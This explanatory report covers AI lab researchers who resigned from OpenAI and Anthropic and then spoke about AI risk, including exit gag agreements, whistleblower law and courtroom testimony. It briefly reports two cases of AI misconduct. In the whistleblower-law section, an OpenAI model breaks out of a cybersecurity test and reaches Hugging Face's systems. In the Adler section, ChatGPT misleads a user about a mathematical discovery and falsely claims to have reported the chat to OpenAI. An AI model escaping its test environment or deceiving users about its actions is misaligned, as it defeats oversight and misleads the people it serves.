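# AI lab researchers who resigned and then spoke publicly about AI risk

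## What limits what a lab employee can say

Since 2024, several researchers have resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic and then publicly described their worries about the work. Both companies, like Google DeepMind, are frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. The worries mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024, and Miles Brundage, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler left OpenAI later that year. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

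Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how his words affected Google, and added that Google had behaved responsibly. By his account, the job itself limited what he could say, not a gag clause.

Many researchers who fear what they are building say so only after leaving, and outsiders often first learn of the worry from a departure statement. In hindsight, the period before it can look like silent employment, which means working at a lab while keeping serious worries about its work out of public view. Some of that silence is a choice, but some comes from restraints that apply to anyone who works at a lab. Not all of these restraints end when the employee leaves.

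The confidentiality duty that employees accept when they join a lab continues after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign anything new when he left in 2024, but he still described himself as not completely free to speak because of what he had signed when he joined. The duty covers more than trade secrets in the narrow sense. A researcher whose forecast of AGI rests on unpublished results can state the forecast but not the reasons for it, which makes it hard to persuade anyone.

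Publication review, a company's check on what its staff may publish about their work, applies only to current employees. They need approval to publish an account of internal research even if they say they are speaking for themselves and not for their employer. Former employees don't need approval, though confidentiality still limits what they can write. Brundage named limits on publishing among his reasons for leaving.

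Labs pay partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Vested equity is what the employee has already earned, and unvested equity is normally lost on leaving. The prospect of losing unvested equity can keep employees quiet, but only while they stay at the lab. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity there vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Vested equity can keep people quiet even after they leave, because shares in a private company are hard to sell except in sales the company arranges, known as tender offers, and a former shareholding employee who annoys the company could lose access to them.

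Loyalty and fear for one's career can keep employees quiet indefinitely. The field is small, and the next employer may well be a friend of the last one. Direct evidence of retaliation is scarce and hard to interpret. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point to a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and she denies the misconduct it cited. Neither outsiders nor colleagues considering whether to object to the next launch can tell which account is right.

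The last restraint is the non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that forbids a person to criticise the company, sometimes for life. It usually comes later than the other restraints, because labs have tended to put it in exit papers. An employee who waited until leaving to speak could then be asked to sign a new promise not to criticise the lab.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a general release, a document that gave up legal claims against the company and included a non-disparagement term. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a description of the terms by Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who saw the agreement. Signatories could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Because of this secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee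 who stayed silent had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

Employees who left OpenAI without signing the exit agreement stood to lose vested equity that they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. According to Piper's reporting, the underlying contract allowed sixty days to sign, but the company gave some people only seven and extended the deadline when they objected. When one departing employee disputed the threat to cancel equity, OpenAI raised the possibility of exclusion from future tender offers. This second threat was nearly as effective and easier to defend on paper, because a shareholder who cannot sell still formally owns the shares.

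Kokotajlo declined to sign. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) quotes him as having "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI." Sayidali and colleagues put the equity at stake at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo guessed that it was about 85% of his family's net worth. Most people would not consider giving up that much, but he wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company and that he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

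Events then moved within a week:

- On 17 May 2024 Vox published Piper's first report.
- On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling it, and wrote: "i did not know this was happening and i should have."
- On 22 May Vox published leaked documents. As Gizmodo reported, Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk.
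- On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed.

How much Altman knew is still disputed. He had signed the incorporation documents that gave the company its power to claw back equity, and other executives had signed the exit papers. It is therefore hard to believe that the leadership had never heard of the power, but this does not prove that Altman knew how staff were using it on departing employees. Fortune (2025) reported a court declaration in which Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of lying directly to employees about his knowledge of the company's practices. The accusation may be true, but it is one side's evidence, since Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

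On 23 May, OpenAI released a majority of its past employees from their non-disparagement obligations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release applied "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual," meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior employees are the most likely to have negotiated such terms. OpenAI also promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress. Critics noticed that the release message did not mention tender offers.

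Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its cofounders, said the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity. But it had included such terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish wrote that this routine use conflicted with the company's mission, that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so. He said some of the earlier agreements had been unclear about whether signers could disclose them. A former employee replied that his agreement had clearly forbidden him to mention that it existed. Anthropic then acknowledged that it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and repeated that everyone was now free to discuss them.

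OpenAI's terms are the more serious case because they put at risk pay for work already done, whereas a person can turn down severance and keep everything they have earned. But a secret agreement of either kind makes a former employee's silence equally hard for an outsider to interpret.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's message, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the labs hold a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and confidentiality agreements stop them. They asked the labs to commit to four principles:

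1. Make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risk, and do not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise risk concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism in which current and former staff may take such concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets.
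4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced AI", a 2024 open letter from current and former lab employees, asked AI companies to commit to four principles. OpenAI had by then largely conceded the first, which was to stop using agreements that bar employees from criticizing the company over risks. The fourth goes furthest because it would excuse some breaches of confidentiality, protecting employees who disclose risks publicly after other processes have failed. The signatories added that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it before going public.

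Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories came from OpenAI, seven of them former employees and four current. The other two were a former employee of Google DeepMind and a current one, Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked at Anthropic. Seven people signed by name and six anonymously. All four current OpenAI employees withheld their names, which fits the idea that employment keeps people quiet. But two former employees also withheld theirs, so resigning had not removed whatever they feared. Hinton endorsed the letter, as did the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

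### What the law protects

The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, partly addresses this and works in two tiers.

The first tier covers all employees of a frontier developer. California already protected workers who report suspected violations of law to a government agency or to a superior. SB 53 gave the labs new legal duties, so their employees now have more kinds of violation to report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an employee can now tell the authorities that a large lab is not following its own published safety framework, or has made materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This tier does not cover contractors,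 although labs often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

The second tier protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only from a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this definition could cover a large share of a lab's staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

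The danger must also be large enough. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Sayidali and colleagues raise the case of the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether any current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Under SB 53, protection would depend largely on whether the employee could reasonably have expected a billion dollars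 of damage.

SB 53's section 1107.1 would not protect a researcher who posts publicly that their lab's work could end in human extinction. The text published by FindLaw protects a covered employee's disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, but not to the public or the press. LawAI also reads the section as excluding public disclosures, even when danger is imminent, and doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The subject of the warning might qualify, because extinction exceeds the threshold of 50 people and loss of control is a listed risk, but a general forecast about the next decade may not meet the statute's requirement of a "specific and substantial danger".

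Where the protection applies, an employee must first show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, and a court can order temporary relief while the case is pending. But the state can fine the lab at most $10,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a large lab.

A proposed federal law would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. A group of 22 organisations wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to Grassley's office. Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 1792*, records no step after the referral. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections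 as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Both were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

The federal bill explicitly covers former employees and contractors. It has no threshold of 50 people, requiring only a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and it protects disclosures to Congress. A successful claimant would get reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights, including an exit agreement like OpenAI's. But the U.S. Senate text also protects only disclosures to officials and people inside the company, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill treats a departure statement as whistleblowing.

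SB 53 now requires large developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report catastrophic risks anonymously. Developers must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with their officers and directors each quarter. The requirement resembles the second principle of the Right to Warn letter, but leaves out the independent organisation. LawAI warns that companies could probably work out who wrote a report, and that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

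The labs have also made their own promises. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that affirms its employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. The same month, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The promise appears in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rulebook for managing risks from its models. This promise covers public speech, which the statute does not, but Anthropic can rewrite the policy.

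## What they said when they left

The four best-known departure statements from OpenAI appeared between May 2024 and January 2025. In each, the researcher wrote about one or more of three subjects: why they were leaving, what was wrong at the company, and what they feared for the world. News coverage often treated these as the same thing, although someone can fear for the world and still think well of their employer, or quit over resources without making any forecast.

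### Jan Leike

Leike resigned in the same week as Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist. The two had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in summer 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike announced his exit on Wednesday 15 May 2024 and explained it on X that Friday.

Jan Leike said he left OpenAI because of a dispute with its leaders. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) quote him as saying he had disagreed with them about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" before they reached a "breaking point."

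He wrote that his team at OpenAI had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute, the processing power that AI experiments need. He wanted the company to put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and he thought safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He wrote much less about the risk to the world. He said that building machines smarter than humans is inherently dangerous and that serious thought about AGI is long overdue, but he gave no probability or date.

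Five people familiar with the team's work backed up the complaint about compute to reporters and said the shortage got worse after OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, though one source disputed part of this. Fortune later reported that the team never got the 20% of compute that OpenAI had promised it, according to *End of an Era*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete.

OpenAI's leaders did not contest any of this. Altman replied the same day that Leike was right and "we have a lot more to do" (CNN, 2024). That Saturday, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer answer, which Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) described as a public reaffirmation of their commitment to safety. The full text, in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, lists steps the company had already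 taken, such as adopting a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. They added that they didn't know when they would reach their safety bar for future releases and that they would accept delays. They did not mention compute or the Superalignment team.

OpenAI confirmed to CNN that it had begun to dissolve the team "in recent weeks" and was moving its members into other research groups, which a spokesperson said would serve the same goals better. The timing suggests that the break-up started before Leike left and was not simply a result of losing him. Spreading safety researchers across groups has the advantage of putting them closer to the models being built. But the team was already losing arguments about compute, and dissolving it presumably didn't help its former members win more of them.

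Sutskever's farewell was much friendlier. He said he was confident that the company's AGI would be safe and good for people, as Goldman and Kahn reported. He had voted to remove Altman the previous November, then changed his mind. Perhaps he had come to trust the company, or perhaps he preferred to leave quietly. Both men also left before OpenAI dropped its exit agreements, so Sutskever may not have felt free to criticize the company.

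Leike then joined Anthropic (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He evidently objected more to OpenAI's priorities than to building frontier AI. He asked his former colleagues to change the culture from inside and told them he was counting on them.

### Miles Brundage

Brundage announced his exit on 23 October 2024, two days before his last day. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI, most recently as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the executives and the board. He gave several reasons for leaving in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* and said they were hard to rank.

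One reason Brundage gave for leaving was that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write the company's own rules, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much." Meyer summarised this as OpenAI placing increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could say. Brundage's own wording is milder, and he named no paper or finding that the company had blocked.

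He also wanted to be less biased, and for others to see him that way. It is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there, he wrote, and people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He especially wanted to argue from outside that policymakers should act faster, because people often dismiss such claims as hype when they come from a lab. Permission to publish would not have fixed that credibility problem. He accepted that he would lose access to some information about the newest systems, but thought the public evidence was enough to justify urgency.

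He had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps he saw, and he thought he could do more to help the world prepare from outside.

Brundage's most widely repeated line was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't either. He didn't think this was controversial among OpenAI's leaders, and he distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. The second question mattered more, since nobody then claimed to have built AGI, but he left it open. He wrote that the answer depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turn out to be, though he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy the rest of his career.

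He was gentle with OpenAI throughout. He warned that companies won't necessarily give safety the attention it deserves, but added that he did not mean OpenAI specifically. He thought most people with the chance to work there should take it. In his farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete reproduces, he told them that people usually overestimate the downsides of raising concerns and that speaking up within the company was their "obligation".

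An OpenAI spokesperson told Meyer that the company was excited to learn from Brundage's independent research and follow its impact. OpenAI also offered to support his planned nonprofit with money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and told him it would not review the resulting work before publication. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

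OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The team's economists, who had recently become a separate group, moved under the company's new chief economist, and the rest of the staff went to other teams. Brundage was handing some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. In early 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred that team's seven employees elsewhere.

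Some observers didn't take Brundage's friendly tone at face value. Obsolete noted that his exit coincided with reports of OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, and quoted a commentator who inferred that he had stopped advising the executives because they weren't listening. It also suggested that he might have held back because harsh criticism could scare safety-minded people away from a lab that needs them. Meyer wondered whether the loss of the economics group, after earlier cuts to Brundage's remit, had finally prompted him to leave. These are guesses, since a mild statement can reflect either tact or contentment, and Obsolete allowed that Brundage might simply have had few complaints.

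### Rosie Campbell

Campbell had worked closely with Brundage and, according to Roots of Progress' *Rosie Campbell*, led OpenAI's Policy Frontiers team, which looked for important, neglected policy questions. In late November 2024 she published the farewell she had posted on the company's Slack. She left because, with Brundage gone and the AGI Readiness team dissolved, she could no longer see a place inside OpenAI for her kind of work and thought she could pursue the company's mission better elsewhere.

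She credited OpenAI with supporting that work, which included research on whether digital systems might be sentient. But some changes over the previous year had "unsettled" her, as had the loss of so many people who had shaped the culture. She did not name the changes, so outsiders cannot check whether they happened or were bad.

She expressed her worry about the world as advice to those staying. She asked them to consider that the current approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems they expected this decade, and to remember that building AGI was only part of the mission. She also urged them to "say true things even if they are inconvenient". That advice would suit almost any workplace, and she didn't write that people at OpenAI were not saying true things. OpenAI does not appear to have replied to her publicly.

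### Steven Adler

Adler left in mid-November 2024, before Campbell's announcement, but did not announce it until 27 January 2025. He had spent four years at OpenAI on safety work that included tests for dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2025) reports in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and unsure whether humanity would last long enough for him to retire.

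In the posts that NDTV and Nolan quote, Adler said he had left OpenAI and would miss many parts of the job, then described what frightened him about AI. NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* (2025) presents that fear as his reason for resigning. It may well have been, but he doesn't connect the two in the quoted posts.

He hardly criticised OpenAI either, and focused instead on competition between labs. He wrote that no lab has a solution to alignment, and that the faster the labs race, the less likely anyone is to find one in time. If one lab slows down to be careful, he argued, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes every lab to go faster. He called the race "a very risky gamble, with huge downside", and hoped the labs would be candid about the safety regulation needed to stop it.

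OpenAI could have addressed much of Leike's complaint on its own by giving his team more compute. Adler thought no single lab could fix the problem he described just by improving its own conduct.

Readers can assess most of this without inside information. Nolan quotes Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley, making a similar argument about the race. Adler's inside knowledge does add some weight to the claim that no lab has solved alignment, since he would have been well placed to hear of a solution at OpenAI, though not at the other labs.

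Neither Nolan nor NDTV included a reply from OpenAI. On the day Adler posted, Altman responded to a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by calling the competition "invigorating" and saying OpenAI would bring some releases forward. This is close to the behaviour Adler was describing, although Altman wasn't answering him.

### Who left in order to speak

| Person | Date of statement | Role at OpenAI | Stated reason for leaving | What came next |
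|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | 17 May 2024 | Co-lead of Superalignment | Long disagreement over priorities | Anthropic |
| Brundage | 23 October 2024 | Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness | Freedom to publish, independence, advice already given | Independent policy work, with a nonprofit planned |
| Campbell | Late November 2024 | Policy researcher | No place left for her work | A break, with no job announced |
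| Adler | 27 January 2025 | Safety researcher | None in the quoted posts | A break, then independent research |

Of the four, only Brundage clearly gave freedom to speak as a reason for leaving. Leike left after losing an argument, and Campbell left after losing her team. Adler waited about ten weeks to say anything, which suggests that he didn't quit in order to talk. But people who leave for other reasons can still find that they have more to say, or more freedom to say it. By September 2025, Adler was an independent researcher with his own newsletter, according to Frazier and Adler (2025) in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law.

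Their statements also show that Leike and Brundage had spoken up at work before they left, though the public had heard little of what they were telling their bosses. Leike had argued with OpenAI's leaders for a long time. Brundage had advised the board, and colleagues thanked him for raising concerns.

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February 2026. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he praised his colleagues but wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI, and that Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In her New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted, she accepted advertising in principle but feared that it would give OpenAI strong incentives to manipulate users who had confided in ChatGPT.

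### What a departure statement can show

People draft these texts carefully, sometimes with help. Brundage thanked 29 people for comments on earlier versions, including Altman, Jason Kwon and Adler. An author who shows criticism to the chief executive before publishing may soften it, even if nobody asks. But Altman could also have objected if Brundage was wrong about what OpenAI's leaders believed, which makes the remark about readiness somewhat more credible if it was in the draft Altman saw.

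Confidentiality also limited what Sharma could disclose. He wrote in a footnote that he had set out his concerns about pressure on Anthropic's values in two internal documents, which he would have liked to share but could not. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the documents would have strengthened his case.

A larger problem is that researchers chose whether to speak publicly. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, only about 16 remained by that August. He said the others had not coordinated their exits but were "individually giving up". Few of them left with a well-known statement. Counting only such statements would miss people who had presumably found a better job, and others who may have had worries they felt unable to publish.

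One public resignation reveals little about the people who stay, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, and each worried employee independently has a 1% chance per year of resigning publicly. If *n* employees are worried, the chance that none of them resigns publicly that year is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one public resignation is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Worried staff (invented) | Share of the lab | Chance of at least one public resignation in a year |
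|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 400 | 40% | 98% |

A resignation is about three and a half times as likely when 100 people are worried as when 20 are, so seeing one is decent evidence against "almost nobody is worried". But it is only about one and a half times as likely when 400 are worried as when 100 are, so an outsider who was unsure whether some or many people were worried should still be unsure.

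Counting resignations helps more, at least in theory. With the same invented 1% rate, the chance of four or more public exits in a year would be 57% if 400 people were worried and about 2% if 100 were. But nobody knows the real rate. If each worried person had a 4% chance of resigning publicly, 100 of them would produce as many exits on average as 400 do at 1%. The rate can also change without anyone becoming more worried. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, public criticism could cost former employees money, so a rise in departure statements after May 2024 could reflect more worry or just a lower financial risk.

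Researchers also don't decide to leave independently of one another. Campbell named Brundage's exit and the end of their team among her reasons, so her departure was partly a result of his. Four statements from one company in less than nine months therefore provide somewhat less information than four independent statements would.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. The petition is a better gauge of employee opinion than the resignations, because signing is much easier than quitting. The count is still only a minimum for how many employees want the option of a slower pace, since some who agreed will have been afraid to sign. It also doesn't show whether the signers share Leike's opinion of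 OpenAI or Adler's fear that humanity won't make it.

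## What they said afterwards, in print and in court

Researchers usually write their departure statements within days of leaving, when they still have friends at the company and may not have another job. Several have since said much more in newsletters, in a court filing and under oath. Campbell, Adler and Brundage have become more specific, and more critical of OpenAI, than they were when they left. Leike joined a competitor, and his later writing is mostly about research.

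### The brief by twelve former employees

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. By then he owned a competing lab, xAI.

On 11 April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit to accept an amicus brief (a filing from people who are not parties to a case) on behalf of twelve former OpenAI employees. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists them as Steven Adler, Rosie Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Most had worked on safety, alignment or policy. Brundage and Leike did not sign.

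The twelve mainly objected to OpenAI's plan to restructure, which they feared would end the nonprofit's control over the business. Losing that control "would fundamentally violate its mission," they wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). Nonprofit control lets directors who answer to a mission hold back a product even when investors would lose money. Adler had hardly criticised OpenAI in January, but had now joined a filing that accused it of betraying its purpose.

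Markov went furthest, calling OpenAI's charter, its public pledge to develop AGI for everyone's benefit and avoid a dangerous race, a "smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic staff. In the same declaration, he accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements and reasoned that Altman was probably lying about the charter too. That is a guess about Altman's character, even if Altman did lie about the agreements. Markov worked for a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot if Musk won.

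OpenAI did not comment directly on the filing's allegations about Altman. It said its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, the same structure as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work." It was fair to point out where some of the signatories worked, but OpenAI did not address their main worry, which was that the nonprofit could survive and still lose control.

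Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. According to the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, she wrote in her order that it contained "factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues she then had to decide. She had accepted a brief from the advocacy group Encode Justice earlier, when she was considering whether to block the restructuring, which was the subject of both briefs. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The former employees may have added some pressure, but the attorneys general had legal power over the plan.

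### Campbell's testimony

Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness on 7 May 2026. She had written in her farewell note only that some changes at OpenAI had "unsettled" her, and she described several of them in court.

She testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products, according to Piedmont Exedra. After the board fired and rehired Altman in November 2023, two independent directors left, and she worried that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience." When OpenAI dissolved her team, about half of the team left the company instead of taking other jobs there, according to SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider report.

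Her most specific claim was that a GPT-4 model had been released in India through Microsoft's search engine Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had assessed it. The board is an internal group that reviews models before release.

Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who left, also said in a deposition that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. She said he had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department told him the model did not need the safety board's review. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth.

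The three may not all have been describing the same event. There may have been two, one involving Bing and one involving GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyers also complained that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without going through OpenAI's safety review, which sounds closer to Campbell's account than to McCauley's. Either way, Campbell was not the only former insider to testify about problems with the review process. None of the three is reported as saying that a skipped review hurt anyone. David Schizer, a nonprofit law expert hired by Musk's side, argued that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

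Campbell also helped OpenAI by conceding that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety, which was awkward for Musk. She had signed the 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return, which outsiders often read as a vote of confidence in him. But she explained that she had signed because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

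Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products need huge amounts of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." This was one of her weaker answers, because Leike had complained that safety research itself was short of computing power, and much of OpenAI's computing power came through deals with Microsoft, which expected a return.

On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors didn't have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict neither supports nor undermines Campbell's account. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

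### Adler's newsletter

In spring 2025, Adler wrote about how to change the race he had described in January. On 16 April, in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, he proposed a "minimum testing period" for the most advanced models, under the line "When rushing wins, we all lose." If every lab had to test for at least the same length of time, no lab could get ahead by testing for less. Two weeks later he argued against relying on a "race to the top", Anthropic's phrase for the hope that a careful lab's example will lead its competitors to improve, and said he wanted minimum safety practices for everyone.

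A minimum testing period has two weaknesses. A lab could run poor tests and wait for the time to pass, and an American rule would not bind a Chinese lab. Adler addressed the second problem in May, arguing that competition with China was not really a race and that its "real endgame" was for each country to contain dangerous AI and verify that the other was doing so. That would require an international agreement, which is much harder to get than a testing rule.

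Adler also began to hold OpenAI to its promises. The company had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models, for example to see whether extra training on virology data would make a model more useful for building a biological weapon. It had done this only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model, and had not reported such results for newer ones such as o1. Goldbach (2025) quotes Adler as saying, "If it is not following through on this commitment, the public deserves to know." Anyone could have compared the commitment with the published results, but a former employee who worked on dangerous-capability tests is more likely to think of it.

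That autumn Adler studied a conversation of about a million words between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. The chatbot had convinced Brooks that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula (Nolan, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, 2025). When Brooks grew suspicious, ChatGPT claimed to have reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which Adler knew from his years there it could not do. One transcript shows that this failure can happen, but only OpenAI has the data to determine how often it does.

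OpenAI published some of that data in late October and claimed it had reduced harmful responses. The next day, the New York Times ran an essay by Adler, who argued that the public needed proof that the company had fixed the problem, rather than just its word. He had already explained in his newsletter that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company," a passage quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. That tendency doesn't mean OpenAI's figures were wrong.

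### Brundage and Leike

Brundage had been careful not to single out OpenAI when he left, but he began to criticise it by name a little sooner than Adler did. In March 2025 OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety that presented its cautious release of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a product of older thinking about AGI. Brundage, who had worked on that release, accused the company of rewriting its history. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was the same approach it now called its new philosophy. He worried more that if OpenAI treated the caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, it might start to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would delay anything.

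The dispute was about public events he had taken part in, so confidentiality hardly limited him. An employee would also struggle to get this kind of criticism through publication review.

In January 2026 he then launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier labs. Auditors would check a company's safety claims against non-public information. The institute grades audits by how much trust they require. In the weakest kind, auditors depend heavily on what the company chooses to show them, while the strongest should work even if the company tries to deceive them. If such audits became normal, the public would depend less on what former employees are willing and able to say. But labs have to let the auditors in, and few would volunteer for the strongest kind unless a law or an insurer required it.

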